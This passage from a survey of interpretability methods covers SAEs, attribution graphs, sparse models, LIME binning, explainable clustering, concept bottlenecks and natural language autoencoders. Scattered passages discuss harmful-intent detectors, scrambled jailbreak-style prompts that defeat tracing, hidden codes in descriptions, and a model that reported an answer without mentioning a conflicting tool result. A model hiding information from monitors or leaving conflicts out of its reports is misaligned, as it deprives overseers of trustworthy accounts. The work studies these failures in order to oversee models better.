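If readable features describe what the model uses, they should also be good for controlling it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. Each SAE got an automated interpretability score and a steering score. To measure steering, the researchers steered each model with individual features while it answered requests. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

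The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298, where 0 means no relationship. The SAE with the more readable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and slightly negative for those with 520 or 820. Each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the negative values could be due to chance.

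Many features barely affect the model's output, so the researchers next selected those with larger effects. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Choosing features this way improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. After this selection, interpretability had almost no correlation with utility, but this result is harder to interpret because the researchers compared interpretability with each SAE's gain from selection, and an SAE that already steered well had less to gain.

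Noise in automated interpretability scores probably weakened both correlations. Even so, an engineer who wants to steer a model would do better to test each feature's effect than to pick features with the clearest labels.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the raw activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on prompts from different sources than the training examples. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on prompts from other sources. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

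One of the team's checks suggests that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features, also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

Features can also change when the meaning of a request doesn't. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant sentences or formatting to 1,000 prompts. In all 27 SAEs they tested, these additions changed the features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. Mei and Ma also built safety classifiers on SAE features from two language models. Knowing which features had shifted helped predict where the classifiers would repeatedly fail, raising AUC from 0.863 to 0.935 for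 one model and from 0.901 to 0.958 for the other.

DeepMind's comparison favors probes in one respect, because a probe needs labeled examples of what it should detect. An auditor looking for a problem nobody has thought of has no such examples, but could still find an unexpected feature by reading an SAE's labels. Neither study tested SAEs for this.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant for this more open-ended work. They trace how features affect one another and the model's output. Anthropic used them to find two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

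Ameisen and colleagues start by building a replacement model. An SAE describes activations at one point in the network, but explaining the computation also requires showing how one set of activations produces the next. They therefore train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers.

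This model is a poor substitute for the original on its own. For a small 18-layer language model, the best version had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones, where the original was more than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% with 235 active.

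To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the right mechanism.

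With attention fixed, features affect one another linearly, so the researchers can draw these effects as a graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so an output can't be traced back past them.

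Two scores measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score counts only influence that the graph can trace all the way from the prompt to the output. It is stricter because losses compound at each step. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence is traceable over two steps and 51% over three. On one example prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer scored nearly the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

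These graphs are still far too large to read, with up to millions of arrows for a short prompt. To prune them, the researchers put the relative strengths of the arrows in a matrix A and add up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

They then keep the nodes with the most influence on the output and count the deleted ones as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, four levels of pruning gave these results:

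| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 loses 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds arbitrarily, by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. They then merge related nodes and draw a simplified diagram of the most interesting ones. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is a math problem.

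In one case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a scrambled mixture of capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder probably predicted the activations badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual, so explanations may be missing where overseers most need them.

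Other gaps produce no error node. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. A graph of active features also omits features whose inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features were off, and they have to add those features to the graph by hand.

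The researchers test graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow. For 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which is close to the correct sum but has the wrong last digit, consistent with the graph. Across many pairs of features, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got worse over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short stretches of the computation than long ones.

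Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word that the model had planned before starting the line. In the rest, the absence of such features could mean either that the model had not planned ahead or that the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

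### Making the model itself sparse

A different approach is to train a language model that needs no replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

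The researchers gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuit for the quotation task was small enough to follow by hand. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general text.

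The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers had not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current commercial models have. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, with preliminary success, but the sparse model is then a surrogate again and can differ from the ordinary model it is meant to explain.

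### Going back to neurons

The other alternative is to read the model's own neurons. Many neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things, supposedly because models have more concepts than neurons, so researchers turned to learned dictionaries. Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for the image model that first led researchers to it, and that the model's confusing neurons came mostly from faults in its architecture. In later designs of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

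Neuron activations in language models are also fairly sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model on a grammatical agreement task. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That model sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons per layer in the chosen experts. The test did not change another subnetwork that processes every token, so the total number of neurons in use is higher.

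This model may be unusually sparse. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Larger models therefore use more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap answered three common objections to using neurons to explain models by examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. The first objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The second is that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the network. The third is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a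 model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that those neurons generally represented related concepts. An explanation that uses so many neurons may still be very long, even if each neuron is readable.

Using neurons removes the reconstruction error but doesn't guarantee correct labels. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this test easy. In a harder test, the language model had to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting those estimates for the real activations repaired some of the damage from switching the neuron off, about 73% of the most the method could have repaired.

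Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoder features clearly beat neurons on both readability and accuracy. For that comparison, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. A positive threshold discards all negative activations, which Tigges and colleagues found influential in the model they studied, so the comparison may have put neurons at a disadvantage.

Neurons have had mixed results in practical tests, similar to those of SAEs in DeepMind's tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labeled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors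 that further training had added to a model.

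## Bins, thresholds and on/off features (discretization)

Even a short list of inputs or active features contains numbers, such as an income of $43,200 or a feature strength of 2.7. Many explanations replace these numbers with a few categories, such as "income between $40,000 and $60,000" or "feature on". This constraint, called discretization, matches the way people usually state rules, but it treats all values in the same category as equal.

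Suppose a model's output equals its input, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An explainer cuts the range into four equal bins and describes each one by its average output (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875). The output has a variance of 1/12 overall and 1/192 within each bin, so the explanation loses 1/16, or 6.25%, of the variance. With p equal bins, it loses 1/p².

This fit is very good, but the explanation is wrong about small changes at every point. It gives the same prediction for inputs of 0.01 and 0.24, although the model's outputs differ by 0.23. Its predictions for 0.24 and 0.26 differ by 0.25, although the model's outputs differ by only 0.02. If the input were income, an applicant would conclude that a small raise makes no difference, or that it makes a large difference if their income is close to a boundary. More bins make the jumps smaller, but the explanation's slope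 within each bin is still zero.

### How LIME handles tables

LIME can delete a word from a document, but it can't delete an age from a customer's record, so its default version for tables uses bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how it treats numerical features. LIME first cuts each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make an altered copy of a record, it picks a bin at random for every feature, ignoring any correlation between features. Because the model takes numbers as input, LIME then draws a number from inside each chosen bin, using a bell curve fitted to the training data there, and runs the model on the result.

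The linear surrogate never sees those numbers. For each feature, it receives a 1 if the number fell in the same bin as the original record's value and a 0 if it fell in any other bin. Each copy gets the weight

π = exp(−m ÷ 2ν²)

where m is the number of features that landed in a different bin and ν sets the width of the neighborhood. By default, ν² is 0.75 times the number of features. A copy that differs from the original in every feature therefore still gets exp(−2/3), or about half, of the full weight. LIME's explanations are called local, but with these settings they depend on the model's behavior across the whole range of the data.

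Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the surrogate's coefficients settle on exact values as the number of copies grows. If all copies counted equally, the coefficient of feature j would be

β_j = (average output when j is in the record's bin) − (average output when j is in another bin)

For linear models, this also holds with LIME's default weights. In the straight-line example, a record in the top bin gets a coefficient of 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. The coefficients for the four bins, from lowest to highest, are −0.50, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.50.

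LIME compares the record's bin with the other three combined. With equal weights, this keeps 56% of the variance for a record in the top or bottom bin and only 6% for a record in a middle bin, rather than 93.75%.

### What the theory predicts

Some of the results are reassuring. If the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature. For any bounded model, a feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

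However, all records that share the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different outputs. Two nearly identical records on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get very different explanations. In the straight-line example, the coefficient changes from −0.17 to 0.17 as the input passes 0.5, although raising the input always raises the output. Like a SHAP score, the coefficient compares a record with others and does not give the direction of the feature's effect.

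The number of bins can also determine whether a feature appears to matter. With five bins, the middle one in the example has an average output of 0.5, and so do the other four combined, so the coefficient is zero. In Garreau and von Luxburg's test on a linear model of ten features, changing the number of bins from four to five reduced all the coefficients in the explanation of one record to nearly zero.

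LIME can make a different error when explaining models built from decision trees. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features are both in their top quarter, and 0 otherwise. For a record with the first feature in the top quarter and the second in the bottom quarter, no small change to either feature affects the output. If all copies of the record are weighted equally, LIME still gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.25, because the model outputs 1 for copies that keep it in the top quarter and also move the second feature into its top quarter. Garreau and von Luxburg consider such results misleading, but expect them to be less visible when there are many features, because these chance alignments are then rarer.

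An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), found that the width of the neighborhood also matters. It studied a simplified LIME that weights copies by their actual distance from the record. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which the two features matter equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. The later paper shows that this can't happen to a linear model under LIME's default weights, but changing the width could still reverse a coefficient's sign for a non-linear model trained on wine data.

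### Binning the input and binning the explanation

In November 2026, Patel compared how SHAP and LIME respond to binning, using the census classifier described earlier. Patel kept the classifier, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2. Patel tried six binning schemes on the same 120 people and repeated each explanation with different random draws to see how much it varied by chance. In total, Patel generated 3,240 SHAP explanations and 5,400 LIME explanations.

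Binning hardly affected the model. Its AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages, and at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. SHAP's attribution to age typically changed 2.4 to 59 times as much with binning as it did when Patel reran SHAP. LIME's attribution changed more than it did between reruns in only two of the six schemes, partly because LIME varies more from run to run. The three most important features were typically the same with and without binning, so a reader who wanted only a short list of reasons would usually have seen no difference.

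SHAP's response isn't necessarily a fault. Patel proves that, for the version of SHAP in this study, binning the ages gives exactly the same explanation as keeping the original model and changing the ages of both the person being explained and the people they are compared with in the same way. The model received a different input, so a faithful explanation could change too.

Patel turned off LIME's bins for the main comparison, then ran another 3,240 LIME explanations with them on to test bins in the explanation itself. The median local R² was 0.545 without the bins and 0.620 with them. This format constraint could improve the fit because it produces a different kind of explanation, rather than a subset of those available without bins. For example, a coefficient for one middle-aged bracket can describe an income that peaks in middle age, which a straight line can't do.

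The two figures also measure different things. The higher one measures how well the output can be predicted from whether each number is in the person's bin. It does not measure how well the explanation describes the effect of being a year older, which the explanation treats as zero for anyone not about to cross a bin boundary. The two surrogates were also scored on different tests, because LIME draws and weights its altered copies differently when the bins are on. The study covers one dataset, one binned feature and one model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

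### The price of thresholds in clustering

Theorists have worked out almost exactly how much one kind of explanation can lose by using thresholds. Clustering algorithms group similar items, such as a supermarket's customers, without predefined groups. The k-medians method chooses k centers to minimize the total distance from each point to its nearest center, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. The related k-means method uses squared straight-line distance. Either method can produce clusters whose boundaries depend on every feature at once.

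Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed describing clusters with a threshold tree. Each question in the tree compares one feature with one number, for example "is the customer over 40?", and each of the k endpoints is a cluster. At most k − 1 answers explain why a customer is in a given cluster. For a particular dataset, the loss is the ratio

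cost of the best threshold-tree clustering ÷ cost of the best unrestricted clustering

The price of explainability is the largest value this ratio can take on any dataset. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, for two clusters, it is at most 2 for k-medians and 4 for k-means. For k clusters, they showed that it grows no faster than k for k-medians and k² for k-means, and at least as fast as log k for both.

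Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, settled the question for k-medians. The price is at most

1 + H_(k−1), where H_(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)

The bound is 2 for k = 2 clusters, 3.8 for k = 10 and 6.2 for k = 100. They also constructed datasets on which every threshold tree has nearly ln k times the error of the best clustering, so no method of building threshold trees can improve much on the bound when k is large.

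A very simple algorithm achieves it. It starts with the centers of an unrestricted clustering and repeatedly picks a random threshold that separates some of the centers still together, until each center has its own endpoint. To see where the formula comes from, suppose a point's nearest center is at distance 1 and the other k − 1 centers are at a much larger distance D, each along a different feature. The chance that a random threshold separates the point from a given center is proportional to the distance between them. While j distant centers remain, the next threshold separates the point from its nearest center with probability 1/(jD + 1), or about 1/(jD). Summing this over j from k − 1 down to 1 gives H_(k−1)/D. The separation adds about D to the point's distance from its assigned center, so the expected increase is about H_(k−1). The hard part of the proof is showing that no other arrangement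 of centers is worse.

For k-means, Gupta and colleagues narrowed the bounds on how much a threshold tree can increase clustering error. In the worst case, the best tree multiplies the error by a factor between roughly k and k ln ln k, and *SpEx* (2025) still gives that range. Gupta and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best one, so a dataset may have a good threshold tree that nobody can find in practice. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent's proof that the k-medians bound does not require random choices if the number of clusters or features is fixed.

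These are worst cases. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that the ratio is close to 1 for k-medians, even with many clusters, when the clusters are well separated and have few outliers. Larger trees can also reduce the loss. According to *SpEx*, one extended kind of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though it is arguably harder to read.

All of the damage comes from points that the tree separates from their nearest center, and ordinary fidelity scores may barely drop as a result. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, two groups of 500 points lie side by side, and a third cluster consists of two points far above them, one over each group. A standard decision-tree algorithm trained to reproduce these clusters first splits the two large groups apart, which also separates the two distant points. With three endpoints, the tree can match the original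 clustering on 1,001 of the 1,002 points. But it puts one distant point in a cluster with 500 others, and that point's distance from the cluster's center grows without limit as the point moves further away. A tree that split off the two distant points first would make no mistakes.

### SAE features that are either on or off

SAEs have a similar problem with numbers, because a feature's label usually ignores how strongly the feature is active. Many features fit their labels when they are strongly active but not when they are weakly active. In an example from *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), a feature responds to documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its range, but its weaker activations appear in many other kinds of text. An SAE could also store information in the exact strengths of its features, and the labels would leave that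 information out.

Quirke and colleagues tried to prevent this by forcing every strength to be 0 or 1. They added a step to a TopK SAE that sets each positive strength to 1, so the SAE either adds a feature's direction in full or leaves it out. The jump from 0 to 1 gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Most of their experiments used transcoders with an added linear path directly from input to output, trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M.

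The automated interpretability score had two versions, one for whole passages and one for highlighted tokens. On the highlighted-token test, on/off features matched or beat graded ones at every layer and for every value of k. However, the on/off versions reconstructed activations less accurately, and the language model's predictions became worse when these reconstructions replaced its own activations.

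Quirke and colleagues suspect that the hard-to-read information previously held in weak activations moved into very frequent on/off features. At one layer, the most frequent on/off feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no graded feature in the comparison was active on more than 10%. The researchers could not find a meaning for these very frequent features.

An ordinary average hides the problem because it counts every feature equally, however often each is active. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.5 and is active on half of them. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.57. With this weighting, the on/off features lost their advantage, and graded features scored slightly higher overall. The weighted average is more useful to someone reading all the features active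 on a passage, while the plain average is more useful to someone looking for a single clear feature to monitor.

The one exception was the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where on/off features scored 0.88 on the highlighted-token test, compared with 0.78 for graded ones, and still led after weighting, 0.80 to 0.66. This result comes from a single training run, whereas the smaller model's results are averages over three.

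Removing strengths can create features without a clear meaning. Suppose the activations extend 0, 1, 2 or 3 units along some direction. Two on/off features that add 1 and 2 units can reproduce all four values exactly. But the feature that adds 1 unit is then on at strengths 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2, a pattern no ordinary label describes. Three features that switch on in turn at 1, 2 and 3 would be easier to label, but could take up three of the k places instead of two. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction with k features, so it favors the version that is harder to read. Quirke and colleagues did not test whether their frequent features worked this way.

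They conclude that they can't recommend on/off features for most purposes, and suggest that neural activations may never break down completely into parts that each have a single meaning. The evidence for this suggestion is limited because other designs might do better, including the mix of on/off and graded features they propose. Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles serve one main function is evidence against the suggestion, but that estimate also depends on how one treats weak activations.

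A perfect score did not guarantee a correct label. One on/off feature, labeled "the verb 'search' or its variants", scored perfectly on both tests, yet it was off for several uses of "search" in the same passages where it was on for others. As with absorption, the tests missed the exceptions because random text rarely contains them.

On/off features did have a practical use. When Quirke and colleagues built classifiers for particular concepts from a few features, the on/off versions did better than graded ones at three of the four layers they tested. At one of those three layers, the on/off versions scored 66.9% and the graded ones 60.3%.

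### Yes/no concepts

Concept bottleneck models apply a similar idea to the model itself. A model that identifies bird species, for example, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", and then predicts the species from those concepts, whereas an ordinary image classifier goes directly from pixels to species. Users can read the predicted concepts and correct a wrong one to see whether the answer changes.

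If the concepts are strictly yes or no, the second stage receives little information. Three such concepts have only eight combinations, so a model with ten species to identify must confuse some of them. Most designs therefore pass on graded scores, such as 0.8 for "black wings". These scores can carry information beyond what the concept names describe, which researchers call leakage. For example, if two species both have black wings, the first stage can learn to output 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. Both scores round to a correct "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

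*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model achieves 88%, the extra 8 points must come from other information. Correcting a concept can then make the model less accurate, because replacing a score of 0.8 with a plain "yes" also deletes that information.

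The simplest test for leakage uses concepts that have nothing to do with the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) built artificial data with such concepts. The model was still highly accurate with graded concept scores, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5 with yes/no concepts, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) ran a similar test by shuffling the concept labels. The accuracy of a model with yes/no concepts stayed at or near chance. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from another AI model instead of from people, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with the real ones. The test required turning off the label-free method's usual quality check, which would have removed every shuffled concept. The label-free model also became much less accurate when given the true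 value of every real concept, so the shuffled labels were not its only problem.

Long lists of concepts make this kind of leakage easy. An image model summarizes a picture as a list of d numbers. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if straight boundaries can separate the classes in this summary, they very probably still can after the numbers pass through random "concepts", provided the number of concepts is a large enough multiple of d. The concepts could then have any names without affecting the model's accuracy.

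Ordinary evaluations may not detect leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes pairs of models with similar accuracy on concepts and answers but different amounts of leakage. It proposes a score that measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about the answer than the true concepts do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this score to four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A design that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, which fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such designs may leak more. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score alone is not evidence of a faithful explanation.

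*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete list has to be inaccurate. For example, it can't reliably recognize reptiles if nobody included "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes encouraging this by also training the model to answer well when users supply every concept. The paper accepts that leakage may make corrections much less reliable when the inputs change, and may let a model exploit misleading patterns in the data.

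Espinosa Zarlenga adds that, when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This is true of the step from pixels to concepts, where one early study found that a model can predict a concept correctly while relying on unrelated parts of the image. But if the concepts are strictly yes or no, a reader can see and reproduce the whole step from concepts to answer. A reader who sees only "black wings: yes" can't do this when the model uses graded scores.

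Hybrid models add a few unnamed numbers alongside the named concepts as a compromise. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage too, since the unnamed numbers also influence the answer. But the explanation shows these numbers, as an attribution graph shows its error nodes, so a user can delete them and measure how much the answer depended on them. The named scores can still leak unless the designer also restricts them to yes or no.

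## Explanations constrained to be ordinary language

Named concepts and feature labels limit an explanation to a fixed list of terms. Ordinary prose has no such limit and takes no training to read, but a fluent description can be wrong in more ways than a yes/no score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a language model's activations into a written description and rebuilds the activations from that description rather than from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

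### From activations to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives the target model's activations at one layer for one token and writes a description of them. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. A close match means the description contained enough information to distinguish those activations from most others.

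The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five short snippets of text. At one place in the prompt, where the numbers representing a word would normally go, the researchers insert the activations. They cut the reconstructor off after the layer that the activations come from, and a learned formula turns its own activations at the end of the description into the reconstruction. Training reduces the average value of

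‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the target model's activations, rescaled to length 1, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training then makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

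### Why the text stays readable

This objective doesn't require readable text. A string of nonsense would score as well as a sentence if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by starting from written summaries. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 short passages and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, they penalized the verbalizer for moving its word probabilities far from their values after this first stage. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

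These figures do not show how much faithfulness an NLA loses by being readable. Measuring that would require comparing a readable NLA with one that may use any code of the same length.

Zhang and Turner (2026) found in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that the initial summaries have a lasting effect. They trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only the initial summaries. But when they ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence took up space and could not help the reconstructor, because it was the same for every input.

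False summaries were harder to eliminate. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false, and an NLA trained on them still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on normal summaries. Another Claude model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may explain much of the high FVE. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

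### Hidden codes

A description can look like English and still carry information that readers can't see, for instance in the order of its snippets. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. It fell much more when they condensed the text to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but those changes also delete information.

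These tests would probably miss a code based on meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote "mirror" for a lamp, the reconstructor could learn to read "mirror" as "lamp", and translating the text into French would preserve that code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false words. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

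Writing quality declined steadily as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs, even without a code. A logarithm they had applied to the reward may have caused part of the decline. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training but gave clearly better writing at the same FVE.

### False claims and how to read around them

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific claims that the source does not support. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner put the accuracy of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models, at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

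The reconstruction score does little to discourage false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives in descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims clearly affected the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test misses many real effects. Paraphrasing the descriptions also made little difference, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that it relies on the general subject.

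Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

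In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Following the advice requires a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

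### Informative and unsupported at the same time

A single quality score would hide the difference between how much a description conveys and how much of it is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore scored these properties separately. They used one language model as the judge but gave it different material for each score:

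- For utility, it saw only the description and answered questions about the source text or the target model's behavior. In one test, it had to choose the passage's true continuation from ten options.
- For source support, it saw both texts, split the description into claims and checked whether the source supported each one.
- For writing quality, it saw only the description and counted defects such as repetition, unclear wording and contradictions.

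The table gives results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
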